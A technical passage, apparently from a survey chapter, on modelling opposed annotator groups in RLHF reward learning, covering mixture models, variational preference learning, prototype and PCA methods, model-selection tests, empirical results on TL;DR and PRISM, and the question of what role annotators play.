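To see how step 3 works, suppose the two groups are equally common and want opposite responses on every pair. Each group's reward predicts the group's own choice with probability 0.8. An annotator sides with group 1 on two pairs out of three. Group 1 would produce these labels with probability $0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.128$, and group 2 with probability $0.2^2 \times 0.8 = 0.032$, so

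$$m_{j1} = \frac{0.128}{0.128 + 0.032} = 0.8.$$

Each label that favors group 1 multiplies the odds by 4, and each label that favors group 2 divides them by 4. An annotator who sides with group 1 on 9 pairs out of 12 has six more labels for it than against it, so the odds of belonging to group 1 are $4^6 = 4096$ to 1, a probability of 0.9998. The proportion of labels favoring group 1 has risen only from 67 to 75 percent, so the added certainty comes mainly from the larger number of labels.

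The group sizes matter most for annotators with few labels. If group 1 made up only a fifth of the pool, the annotator with two labels out of three would have a 0.5 probability of belonging to it, while the one with 9 out of 12 would still have a probability of 0.999.

A high membership probability shows that one group fits an annotator better than the other, but both may fit poorly. Someone who sides with group 1 on 60 pairs out of 100 has odds of $4^{20}$, about a trillion to one, of belonging to group 1. Yet a real member would side with it on about 80, give or take 4. It helps to check both how certain the memberships are and how well a group's reward predicts each member's choices.

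The next table shows the whole procedure for four annotators who each judged ten pairs and chose the longer response 9, 8, 4 and 2 times. Each group's reward depends only on length, so a single number, the chance of choosing the longer response, describes it. The starting guesses for the two groups are 0.60 and 0.50.

| Round | Group 1 chooses longer | Group 2 chooses longer | Chance that each annotator is in group 1 |
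|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80, 0.73, 0.35, 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.98, 0.95, 0.11, 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 |

A small difference between the starting guesses is enough here. If both had been 0.60, every annotator would have been equally likely to belong to either group, the two refitted rewards would have been identical, and the algorithm would never have separated the groups.

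*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler version for language models. This version places each annotator entirely in the group whose reward gives their labels the highest probability. The annotator with two labels out of three would count fully toward group 1, instead of at 80 percent. In the paper's test, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators, 30 for each of two sets of preferences. After four rounds, the algorithm had put all 60 in the right group on each of three datasets. This was an easy case, because the annotators followed written instructions and the researchers told the algorithm there were two groups.

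In the same experiments, a single reward model was less accurate for a group when that group was heavily outnumbered. When the groups were equal in size, accuracy was 66.8 percent for the first group and 70.4 percent for the second. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy rose to 71.6 percent for the first and fell to 42.0 percent, worse than guessing, for the second.

### How much the second reward may differ

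A developer also has to decide how the groups' rewards may relate to each other.

The strictest choice is an exact sign flip, $r_2 = -r_1$. It adds no parameters to the reward, so it needs the least data. In the example above, it would force the two groups' probabilities of choosing the longer response to add up to 1, giving 0.775 and 0.225 instead of 0.85 and 0.30. Older models of unreliable raters use the same idea. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes CrowdBT, which gives each rater a probability of agreeing with the true preference. A rater at 0.5 is guessing, and one near 0 reliably chooses the opposite of the true preference.

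Liu and colleagues describe another such model, in which annotator $j$ chooses $A$ over $B$ with probability $\sigma(\beta_j[r(A) - r(B)])$. They present $\beta_j$ as a measure of reliability or expertise, but it can be any real number, and a negative value reverses the annotator's preferences. The labels do not show which side is the expert one, because changing the sign of the reward and of every $\beta_j$ leaves all the predictions the same.

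At the other extreme, each group can have a separate reward model. Separate models can represent any relation between the groups, but a small group may not have enough labels to train its own. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) warns that estimates from a minority's limited data may be extremely inaccurate. If 10 of 100 annotators supply 1,000 of the 10,000 labels, their model has to learn from those 1,000 alone that they like short answers and dislike false ones. The other 9,000 labels also show that people dislike false answers, but the separate model cannot use them.

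The middle course is to share the features and let each group weight them differently:

$$r_g(x,y) = w_g \cdot \varphi(x,y).$$

The function $\varphi$ turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, and the weights $w_g$ may differ between groups in size and sign. Suppose both groups give accuracy a weight of 2, but one gives length a weight of 1 and the other gives it a weight of −1.

| Pair of responses | Group 1 chooses A | Group 2 chooses A |
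|---|---|---|
| Only A is accurate, and A is longer | 95% | 73% |
| Only A is accurate, and A is shorter | 73% | 95% |
| Both are equally accurate, and A is longer | 73% | 27% |

The groups usually agree when two responses differ in accuracy and usually conflict when the responses differ only in length. A model that gives one group the exact negative of the other's reward function cannot represent this, because if one group likes accuracy, the other must dislike it. If the groups are the same size and length is unrelated to accuracy, the best-fitting model of this kind gives accuracy no weight.

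Fitting the mixture may well produce a different solution that hides the conflict. On pairs that differ in both accuracy and length, annotators choose the accurate response 84 percent of the time and their preferred length only 61 percent of the time. If most pairs are like this, the algorithm can predict choices better by putting everyone in one group and ignoring length. An analyst who tried only the sign flip would then wrongly conclude that there were no opposed groups.

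The features usually come from inside a language model. Liu and colleagues list the number of features for several models, such as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. Each additional group then adds 4,096 weights instead of billions of parameters. That may still be too many for a small group, so some methods require every reward to be a combination of a few shared directions. In an example the survey gives from Lee and colleagues, the weights depend on information about the annotator through a low-rank matrix, which is built from only a few such directions.

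The features should not come from a model trained only on the pooled labels. If two groups of equal size have opposite preferences about length, their labels cancel out, and pooled training may discard information about length. It is safer to use features from the original language model, or to train the features together with the groups.

### A continuous variable for each annotator

People may not fall into a few distinct groups. Some like long answers a lot, others a little, and others prefer short ones. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the group with a list of numbers $z$ for each annotator. The reward becomes $r(x,y,z)$, so the same response can have different scores for different people. The sum over groups becomes an integral over all possible values of $z$, which is too hard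 to calculate directly.

Variational preference learning, or VPL, avoids the integral by training two networks together. An encoder reads several labels from one annotator and produces a normal distribution $q(z)$ over that person's likely values. A reward network then scores responses using a value drawn from that distribution. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\Big[\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(w_{ij},z) - r(l_{ij},z)\big)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

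The first term measures how well the reward predicts the annotator's choices. The second penalizes distributions far from a common starting distribution $p(z)$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty (it is unrelated to the reliability $\beta_j$ above). When $\beta = 1$, the expression is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Once trained, the encoder needs only a few pairs labeled by a new person to produce a value of $z$ for them, with no further training.

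Poddar and colleagues tested this with simulated users. In one dataset, two kinds of user agreed on the best and worst of four pets but ranked the middle two in opposite orders. On the conflicting pairs, VPL built on GPT-2 was right every time, while a single reward model was right 63.3 percent of the time. In another dataset, one user judged responses by helpfulness and the other by honesty. VPL was right on 74.8 percent of pairs and the single model on 49.8 percent. The researchers had removed the pairs on which these users agreed, so a single model could hardly do better than chance. The gain would be smaller in a dataset where people mostly agree.

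Rewards for different values of $z$ can also have very different scales, which makes it hard to train one language model on all of them. VPL therefore replaces each score with the response's Borda count, calculated separately for each value of $z$ so that one person's votes do not cancel another's.

The main weakness of VPL is that the reward network can learn to ignore $z$, a failure called posterior collapse. The model then behaves like a single reward model, although it still produces a value of $z$ for everyone. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this with more complex text data and proposed ways to detect it:

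- Count the "active" numbers in $z$, those whose average varies noticeably from one annotator to another. If there are none, the model has collapsed.
- Replace $z$ by random noise. If predictions are just as good, the reward network is not using it.
- Swap the chosen and rejected responses in all of one person's labels. The encoder should place this fictitious opposite at about $-z$. After a collapse, the swap changes nothing.

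Their own method adds a penalty during training that pushes each person and the fictitious opposite toward opposite values of $z$. This does not assume that real groups are opposites. In the example with accuracy and length, real annotators could have the values (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their fictitious opposites would prefer inaccurate answers, but the method does not require any real person to do so.

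The table gives Kim and Kim's results with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, again for simulated users.

| Kinds of user | Single reward model | VPL | Active numbers in VPL | With swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 62.25% | 62.37% | 88% | 63.28% |
| Four | 57.07% | 57.03% | 0% | 61.56% |

With four kinds of user, VPL collapsed at every tested setting of $\beta$. With two, most of the numbers were active, but VPL was hardly more accurate than the single model. Active numbers are therefore not enough to show that a model has learned anything useful about people, and accuracy on new pairs is a better test.

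A later version, *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), estimates $z$ locally for each user. Its starting distribution uses the Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth approximation to choosing one of several categories, so the method moves back toward distinct groups.

### Combining a few prototypes

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, take a position between distinct groups and a free continuous variable. Their starting point is the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed for human preferences. Each person has an ideal point in a space of possible responses and prefers whichever response is closer to it. PAL learns $K$ prototype ideal points and describes each person as a mixture of them:

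$$a_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_{jk}\,p_k, \qquad u_{jk} \ge 0, \quad \sum_k u_{jk} = 1.$$

Training starts with random prototypes and weights. For each batch of labels, it computes the annotators' ideal points and their distances to the two responses, then adjusts the prototypes, the weights and the space to move the chosen responses closer to the ideal points. For a new person, the method keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only the $K$ weights, which takes few labels. A second version makes the ideal point depend on the prompt, so the same person can prefer a detailed answer about medicine and a short one about the weather.

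*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a later implementation in which the reward is the dot product of the ideal point and the response's features, so a person's reward is a weighted average of the prototypes' rewards. With prototypes of (2, 1) and (2, −1) for accuracy and length, someone halfway between them has the weights (2, 0) and cares only about accuracy. A mixture of two distinct groups has no group for this person and would have to assign them to one of the two or treat their membership as uncertain.

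Because the weights cannot be negative, an opposed minority needs a prototype of its own. If every prototype gives longer answers higher rewards, no combination of them can favor shorter ones. Chen and colleagues also warn that many existing datasets come from annotators who followed rigid guidelines, which removes much of the variety in preferences. Changing $K$ cannot recover groups whose preferences were suppressed by those guidelines.

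### Principal components of anonymous labels

The mixture of annotator groups, VPL and PAL all require information about which labels came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can be trained without it, called Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L). P3L extends an approach that Luo and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025.

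For every label, P3L subtracts the features of the rejected response from those of the chosen one. It then applies principal component analysis, or PCA, which finds the directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction $v$ can serve as a reward, $v \cdot \varphi$, and so can its opposite, $-v$. To adapt to a new person, P3L asks for some labels and calculates how well each direction predicts them. If $\bar\ell_i$ is the average logarithm of the probability that direction $i$ gives to the person's choices, its weight is

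$$k_i = \frac{e^{\bar\ell_i}}{\sum_d e^{\bar\ell_d}}.$$

The person's reward is the weighted sum of the directions.

This is consistent with the proof that anonymous labels cannot reveal equal opposed groups. Reversing a label changes the sign of the difference but not its size or axis. People's choices therefore affect PCA only through the average difference, which standard PCA subtracts. The average difference in length is zero both when equal groups are opposed on length and when nobody cares about length, so PCA treats the two cases identically. The directions show how the responses vary, and almost all the information about what the new person wants has to come from that person's labels.

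Subtracting the average can cause a problem when annotators agree. If one response in each pair is accurate and everyone chooses it, the difference in accuracy is always the same, so subtracting the average removes it. PCA would then find no direction for accuracy, even though it is the one thing all the annotators care about. A developer whose groups agree on accuracy but conflict on style would need to add the average difference back as a separate direction.

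Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated driving and robot tasks, with users who each cared about a different objective. They also tried a version that uses annotators' identities to learn better features. The table gives the share of new choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over users.

| Task and number of users | Single reward | VPL | P3L with identities | P3L without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
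| Driving, 3 | 70.2% | 66.7% | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| Reaching for a goal, 4 | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Humanoid robot, 5 | 76.3% | 74.9% | 88.3% | 77.9% |
| Kitchen robot, 2 | 50.0% | 50.4% | 100% | 90.4% |
| Kitchen robot, 3 | 53.2% | 51.4% | 84.1% | 82.7% |
| Kitchen robot, 4 | 55.3% | 51.7% | 78.4% | 72.2% |

Predicting choices was easier than producing the right behavior, and knowing who gave each label improved behavior much more than it improved prediction accuracy. With four kitchen users, robots trained on the anonymous version's rewards completed the user's preferred task in 5 percent of attempts, compared with 66 percent for robots trained with the version that used identities.

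The researchers also trained on all but one kind of user, then adapted to the missing one. On the reaching task, the anonymous version predicted 94.3 percent of the new user's choices. This makes sense if the directions depend mainly on the robot's movements, because the training data may still include movements the missing user would have preferred, even without that user's choices.

P3L also trained faster than VPL. On the humanoid task, its two versions took 7 and 14 seconds, while VPL took about five hours. Comparing P3L's accuracy with VPL's is less informative, because VPL beat a single reward model only on the kitchen task with two users, and only by 0.4 points. On the humanoid task, the researchers gave VPL's encoder only one labeled pair per user, after training had failed with larger sets. They call this failure posterior collapse, but their appendix describes invalid numbers in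 the encoder's output, a different fault from the one Kim and Kim found.

Adapting P3L to a new user took between 15 and 250 labels in the main experiments. More labels make the weights more precise but do not concentrate them on the best direction, because the formula averages over the labels. For example, with the same 0.8 probabilities as before, a direction that matches 9 of 12 labels gets a weight of 2/3 and its opposite gets 1/3, and these weights are the same after 90 matches out of 120. In a mixture of groups, 9 matches out of 12 already give a membership probability of 0.9998, so P3L's weights are not probabilities of belonging to a group.

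None of these experiments shows whether separate rewards help with real people's preferences, which is a question about the evidence from human data.

### Signs of a bad fit

Expectation-maximization can stop at a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve even though a better one exists. Suppose annotators differ independently in whether they like long answers and whether they like refusals. A model with two groups can divide them by length or by refusals, and once it has reached one division, it may never reach the other. Researchers can address this by running the algorithm from many starting points. If the runs end with different likelihoods, the one with the highest likelihood is the best candidate. If several runs end with nearly the same likelihood but group people differently, the data do not support any single grouping.

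Another possible outcome is that one expert handles all the data. PrefMoE guards against this with a training penalty that grows as the experts' average weights move away from $1/K$. This could do harm when the experts represent groups of annotators, because with two experts the penalty would push the weight of a real 10 percent minority toward one half.

Careless raters can also form a group of their own. If a rater sides with group 1 on 55 of 100 pairs, a reward that predicts every choice with probability 0.5 makes those labels almost five million times more likely than group 1's reward does. A spare group in the model will therefore tend to collect such raters. The group is easy to recognize, because its reward gives most pairs nearly equal scores, its members agree with each other only at chance level, and they often contradict their own earlier answers. Using its reward to represent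 a minority's preferences would mean training a language model on noise.

One way to avoid this is to include from the start a group whose labels are modeled as coin tosses, with no reward to fit. Another is to estimate each annotator's reliability along with the rewards. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives a Bradley-Terry model with a quality parameter for each rater and exact formulas for the updates, so expectation-maximization remains simple. If every group has its own reward, it is best to keep the reliabilities positive, because otherwise the model can represent the same opposition as either a reversed reward or a negative reliability.

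Groups may also reflect the prompts that people judged. If half the annotators saw only programming questions and the rest saw only poems, two rewards may fit much better than one even if everyone has the same tastes, because a simple reward cannot describe both good code and good poetry. In that case, an annotator's list of prompts predicts their group about as well as their choices do. To tell whether the groups differ in taste or only in topic, researchers can have some people from both groups judge the same pairs. If they agree, the groups differ only in topic.

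Adding groups keeps raising the likelihood on the training data even when there are already too many, but the extra groups look suspicious. Two groups may have nearly identical rewards, a group may contain only two or three people, or many annotators may have membership probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. The smallest groups often change completely when the algorithm starts from a different point.

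### Choosing the number of groups

Published methods mostly leave the number of groups to the user. Chakraborty and colleagues fixed it at two, *MiCRo* treats it as a setting to tune, and Kalra and colleagues list having to choose the number of components in advance as a limitation of P3L. The direct solution is to test how well models with different numbers of groups predict the judgments of annotators left out of training.

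The analyst sets aside a fifth of the annotators, fits models with one, two, three and more groups to the others, and calculates for each person set aside

$$\ell_j = \log \sum_g \pi_g \prod_i \sigma\big(r_g(w_{ij}) - r_g(l_{ij})\big).$$

Repeating this for the other fifths gives a value of $\ell_j$ for every annotator and every number of groups. The best number of groups is the smallest one after which the average of $\ell_j$ stops rising by more than its standard error. Setting aside some prompts as well prevents a flexible reward function from scoring better by memorizing the training pairs.

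The calculation must use all of a person's labels together, because two equal opposed groups look the same as coin tosses when each label is considered separately. If each group's reward function predicts its members' choices with probability 0.8, adding the second function raises the average $\ell_j$ by about 0.17 for annotators with 3 labels and by about 1.6 for those with 12. With 20 annotators giving 12 labels each, the improvement is nearly four times its standard error. With 3 labels each, it takes about 50 annotators for the improvement to reach twice its standard error.

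When there are few annotators and each has hundreds of labels, it is better to keep every annotator and set aside some of the prompts. The labels on the remaining prompts then determine each annotator's probabilities of belonging to each group, which replace $\pi_g$ in the formula.

A second group can improve these predictions even when nobody is opposed, because grouping careless raters together helps to predict who will be careless. A more specific test uses a model with one reward function for everyone and a reliability $\beta_j$ for each annotator. The analyst fits this model twice, first requiring every $\beta_j$ to be zero or positive and then allowing negative values. If allowing negative values clearly improves the predictions on new items, some annotators reliably choose the opposite of what others do. For groups that share a preference for accuracy and differ only in the style they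 prefer, the analyst should run the same test on pairs of equally accurate responses.

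## Deciding whether opposed groups need separate reward functions

Even when two groups reliably disagree, a second reward function is worth training only if it predicts one group's choices on new pairs better than the pooled function does, and if the developer has a reason to act on that group's preferences. With real annotators, the gains in prediction have so far been small. Whether to act on a group's preferences depends on why the developer collected the annotations.

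### What separation gains and what it costs

The case for separate functions rests on the people whose preferences a pooled model gets backwards. Suppose a minority with a share $m$ of the annotators wants the opposite of the majority on a share $s$ of the pairs, and everyone has fidelity $q$. The best pooled model sides with the majority on the contested pairs, so it predicts the minority's choices there with probability $1-q$ instead of $q$. A function of its own would raise the accuracy of predictions for the minority by

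$$s(2q-1),$$

and would raise average accuracy over all annotators by $m$ times as much. With $m = 0.2$, $s = 0.25$ and $q = 0.8$, the pooled model is right 80 percent of the time for the majority and 65 percent for the minority. Separation gives the minority 15 more points but raises the average by only 3. An average gain of a point or two can therefore hide a large gain for a few people.

The main drawback of separate reward functions is that each group's model has fewer labels to learn from. If the grouping is wrong, splitting the labels brings no benefit. The developer also has to work out which group each future user belongs to.

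A fair comparison requires training one model on all the labels and one on each group's labels, then testing every model on new pairs from every group. If the groups are opposed, group 1's model should be right less than half the time on contested pairs that group 2 judged. Repeating this with random groups of the same sizes shows how much accuracy is lost because the training sets are smaller. The test also needs enough pairs. If two models predict different winners on 20 percent of $n$ pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.2/n}$. A gain of 5 points reaches two standard errors with 320 pairs, but a gain of 1 point requires 8,000.

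### Twenty-one annotators in two groups

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tested separate reward models on TL;DR, a dataset in which annotators choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. They trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on the choices of 21 annotators and learned a list of 16 numbers for each person. They used these lists to divide the annotators into two groups, then trained a reward model for each group. The two group models predicted 53.2 and 52.7 percent of choices correctly, compared with 52.1 percent for a model trained on all the annotators together.

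Both group models beat the pooled one, so separation raised average accuracy by between 0.6 and 1.1 points, whatever the sizes of the groups. The paper gives no error bars and no count of test pairs for these 21 people, but its totals for a larger set of 40 annotators suggest between 12,000 and 24,000 pairs. Models with accuracy this close to chance could easily disagree on half the pairs, which would give the gain a standard error of about 0.5 or 0.6 points, large enough that chance could produce a gain of this size.

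The paper also doesn't report the pooled model's accuracy on each group. If the model was right on 53.5 percent of group 1's pairs and 50.8 percent of group 2's, separate training made the predictions for group 1 slightly worse.

A bigger problem is that none of the three models learned much. Pooled models in other studies reach 60 to 70 percent on the same dataset, so these results can't show whether separation would help a competent model. The evidence for the two groups is also weak. The most negative similarity Shashidhar and colleagues mention between two of the 16-number lists is −0.38, but 21 random lists of that length would typically include a pair near −0.6.

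### One federated model against one per group

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, studied 34 real annotators from TL;DR. They used federated learning, which keeps each person's labels on their own device. A server sends out a model, several people's devices train it on their own labels, and the server averages the results. At the end, each annotator's copy is trained further on that person's labels alone. The table gives average accuracy for the smallest model they tested.

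| Method | Before individual training | After 240 steps of it |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator alone | 51.2% | 54.6% |
| One model, all labels in one place | 58.1% | 61.0% |
| One federated model | 60.8% | 63.0% |
| One federated model per group | 59.1% | 57.1% |
| One federated model, groups sampled equally | 60.6% | 64.4% |

The results come from a single run, and with 50 test pairs per annotator, each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Test error alone could explain the 1.4 points that equal sampling added, but not the 6-point gap between one federated model and a separate model for each group.

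This counts against separating groups that an algorithm has guessed, but it may not apply to groups that have passed a test on new items. The method with a model per group used four models and assigned each annotator to the one with the lowest loss on 50 validation pairs. Since the models were right less than 60 percent of the time, many of the assignments may have been arbitrary.

Larger models did better and gained less from individual training. With Google's Gemma 2B, the ordinary federated model was right 71.3 percent of the time before individual training and 71.5 percent after. A model trained centrally on the same labels was right only 64.7 percent of the time before individual training. The two ways of pooling everyone's labels therefore differed by more than 6 points, which is more than most studies gain by modeling people separately.

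### Small gains and null results on PRISM and TL;DR

Other comparisons use a different mix of a few shared reward functions for each person, so they test whether any kind of separation helps. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) introduces meta reward modeling, which learns a common starting mix and adjusts it to each person with a single training step. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) introduces a method that also estimates how uncertain each person's mix is. Both papers report tests on TL;DR and on PRISM, where more than a thousand people rated chatbot responses.

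| Data and new method | Pooled model | Earlier personalized methods | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, meta reward modeling | 64.4% | 61.5–64.4% | 65.3% |
| PRISM, variational factorization | 60.1% | 59.2–60.8% | 61.8% |
| TL;DR, meta reward modeling | 68.1% | 66.5–68.6% | 69.7% |
| TL;DR, variational factorization | 60.9% | 57.7–61.7% | 62.9% |

In the first row, none of the earlier methods beat the pooled model. Each paper's own method scored best in its tests, but the two papers' results for the older methods differ. PAL, which describes people as mixtures of prototypes, scored 0.7 points above the pooled model on PRISM in one paper and 2.9 points below it in the other. Part of the gain from meta reward modeling comes from a newer base model. With the older base model used for most of the other methods, meta reward modeling beat pooled training on PRISM by 0.5 points.

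These gains are close to the 2.7 points that DesignPref gained from using a separate model for each designer. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports an average improvement of 2.77 percent on PRISM and Chatbot Arena, but its baseline is the best earlier personalized method rather than a pooled model.

PRISM is poorly suited to detecting opposed groups because it has only about nine training pairs per person. If two groups conflict on a fifth of the pairs, only about two of a person's nine pairs help identify their group. A null result on PRISM is therefore weak evidence against the existence of groups that conflict on one subject.

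Community Alignment, a newer multilingual dataset, looks more promising. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), its users pick the best of four responses, a format that can reveal opposed groups even when each person answers once. But users mostly choose their own topics, and only about 2 percent of the conversations start from a prepared prompt that other users also see. A direct test of which users agree with each other would have to rely on that 2 percent.

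Models that predict each annotator's own labels may also be least accurate for dissenters. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that such models work better for people who agree with others, and that having more labels from a person made no significant difference. Some of the badly predicted people may be careless annotators whose labels are too random to predict. Still, a developer who separates groups for the sake of a minority should report accuracy for that minority as well as the average.

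### Why simulated groups give larger gains

Kim and colleagues also simulated 40 annotators in four equal groups. The two responses in each pair differed either in level (elementary or PhD) or in whether they were humorous, and half the annotators always preferred the response the other half rejected. A single reward function can't exceed 50 percent accuracy here, so separate functions are necessary.

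The opposed groups did not need separate training from the start. The federated model began at 50.4 percent, and ten steps of training on each annotator's labels raised it to 92.5 percent, compared with 92.2 percent for models trained from the start on each true group. After 80 steps, the federated model reached 94.7 percent and the separately trained models reached 91.6 percent.

Kim and colleagues explain this by dividing the task into two parts. Every annotator's model has to detect which response is humorous, and the models differ only in whether they favor that response. Averaging them keeps the ability to detect humor while the opposite preferences cancel, so a few training steps are enough to make the averaged model favor either side. Ordinary training on the combined labels did not have this effect. The model it produced started at 51.8 percent and reached only 55.4 percent after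 80 steps, which is another reason not to build group rewards on its features.

The cancellation also takes longer when groups are unequal. With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 annotators and half the usual training, the federated model stayed at 61.8 percent after ten individual steps. Sampling the groups equally raised this to 92.4 percent. With full training, the federated model reached 90.6 percent without equal sampling.

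*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also supports sharing reward functions. An independent model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to match a method that combines shared reward functions.

A new method can outperform a pooled reward model on simulated users even when their preferences aren't opposed. In the paper on variational factorization, simulated people gave different weights to ten existing reward models. None of the weights could be negative, so nobody wanted the reverse of what the ten models reward. The pooled model was still right only 90.4 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent for the new method.

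### Recalibrating raters who use the scale differently

Raters who use a scale differently can look opposed even when they rank responses the same way. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, keeps a single reward model for such people and adjusts its output to each person's use of the scale. If $r_i$ is the model's score for response $i$, person $j$'s rating is

$$a_j r_i + b_j + \text{error}.$$

The offset $b_j$ is high for generous raters, and the slope $a_j$ is high for those who spread their ratings widely. Estimates from a handful of ratings are unreliable, so PEBS moves each one toward the average for all raters, a correction known as shrinkage. The adjusted slope is

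$$\omega_j\,a_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_j)\,a^{\text{all}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{T}{T+V_j},$$

where $T$ is the variance of true slopes between people and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. More ratings make $V_j$ smaller and give the person's own estimate more weight.

For 1,394 people from PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicting a new rating from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale (8.6 percent). Individual estimates without shrinkage gave an error of 23.7. Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5 percent. The offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the reward scores, so they mainly capture how generously people rate.

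As long as a slope is positive, the adjustment can't change which of two responses scores higher, and accuracy on pairs was 68.3 percent both before and after it. The adjustment benefits training methods that use the size of a score difference as well as its sign. In a separate procedure, Raj used the corrected scores to relabel pairs and retrain two language models, and reports accuracy gains of 8.8 and 12.9 points for people outside the training data.

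A person with a negative slope tends to rate responses higher when the pooled model scores them lower. Raj found one such person among the 1,394, with a slope of −0.33. This is some of the most direct evidence that hardly anyone in PRISM reverses the pooled ranking as a whole, but shrinkage toward the average slope may have hidden a few. For example, if the average slope is 4 and a dissenter's own estimate is −2, six ratings might give that estimate a weight of 0.25, making the adjusted slope +2.5. With 72 ratings, the weight rises to 0.8 and the adjusted slope is −0.8. People who dissent on only one subject would not show up.

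Recalibration therefore suits raters who differ in scale but not in direction, though even then its benefits are limited. It made predictions worse for 28 percent of PRISM raters, and with only three ratings per person it did worse than using the average for everyone. On MultiPref, where people choose between responses on an ordered scale instead of rating each one, the gain was 0.5 percent.

### Matching the split without finding the groups

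Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward functions without using information about who gave which label. They aim for the functions to split in the same proportions as the annotators. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B, functions with 60 percent of the total weight should score A higher. The error on a pair is the squared difference between the share of annotators who prefer A and the share of weight on functions that score A higher.

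The method trains one reward model on the vote shares, then trains a second on the remaining error. It recalculates the weights of both and continues adding models in the same way. Halpern and colleagues tested up to eight models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, TL;DR and one simulated dataset. With just two to four models, the error on new prompts was below the lowest error possible for a single function that always picks one winner.

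That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict probabilities. On a 60/40 pair, a single function that always picks A has an error of $0.4^2 = 0.16$, while a Bradley-Terry model that predicts 0.6 has no error. The ensemble's advantage appears when a developer trains a separate language model on each function, because each model can then consistently favor one side.

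The reward functions need not correspond to real groups, since anonymous votes don't show which annotators agree with each other. Halpern and colleagues accept this and look for any set of functions that fits the votes.

The paper's error measure also penalizes the loss of a minority only slightly. If 10 percent of people oppose the rest on everything, deleting their function leaves an error of only $0.1^2 = 0.01$ per pair. The paper's procedure for removing outliers drops functions that disagree too often with the population, so it could delete the minority's function.

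### What annotators are there to do

Even a minority that passes every statistical test may have no claim to its own reward function. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. As *extensions*, they apply the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. As sources of *evidence*, they help establish a fact or what a community believes. As *authorities*, they have standing to decide how the system should behave because they represent the wider population.

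The table applies these roles to a minority that gives the reverse of the majority's answer.

| Role | A medication dose | An excited or a neutral tone | Taking a side in a political controversy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Whichever group differs from the designers is mistaken | The designers' house style decides | Company policy decides |
| Evidence | The minority may be right, so expertise and outside checks matter more than numbers | The split suggests how many users want each tone | The split shows what people think, but not what the system should do |
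| Authority | No vote can make a dose safe | The minority has a claim, though little depends on it | The minority has a claim to influence, perhaps beyond its numbers |

Coyne recommends treating annotators as sources of evidence on doses, as extensions of the designers on tone, and as authorities on political controversy. On this view a factual dispute never justifies two reward functions, since one group is wrong and the developer should find out which. Coyne leaves tone to the designers because the product is theirs. That permits them to use one tone but gives them no reason to refuse users a choice, and a choice of tone does the least harm to anyone else.

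The argument from authority is weaker than it may look for most existing datasets. Coyne thinks annotators have authority only as a random or representative sample of the population, and probably only if the system's designers agree to be bound by their judgments. Four dissenters among twenty designers hired as annotators do not meet that condition, however consistent they are, but their dissent may still be evidence that many users feel the same way.

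The meaning of a low coefficient also depends on the annotators' role. Low agreement is a fault when annotators should converge on a fact or on the designers' view, but Coyne considers agreement coefficients inappropriate when the aim is to record what a population wants. Vague instructions can lead annotators to take different roles. If one tries to follow company policy while another gives a personal opinion, they may disagree systematically about the same response, and two reward functions would preserve a misunderstanding of the instructions.

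Coyne proposes separating the questions before dividing annotators into groups. Annotators would judge accuracy, tone and political content in different tasks, each with its own instructions and way of combining answers. Two groups that look opposed overall may then agree on everything except tone, in which case only the reward for tone would need two versions.

### Using several reward functions

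The most direct use of separate reward functions is to train one language model per group and give each user the model for their group. This requires a reliable way to assign new users to groups, and they may not resemble the annotators. Guessing from nationality or age would be a poor substitute. Raj tested for links between six personal characteristics and how people in PRISM used the scale. Only one link remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2 percent of the variation.

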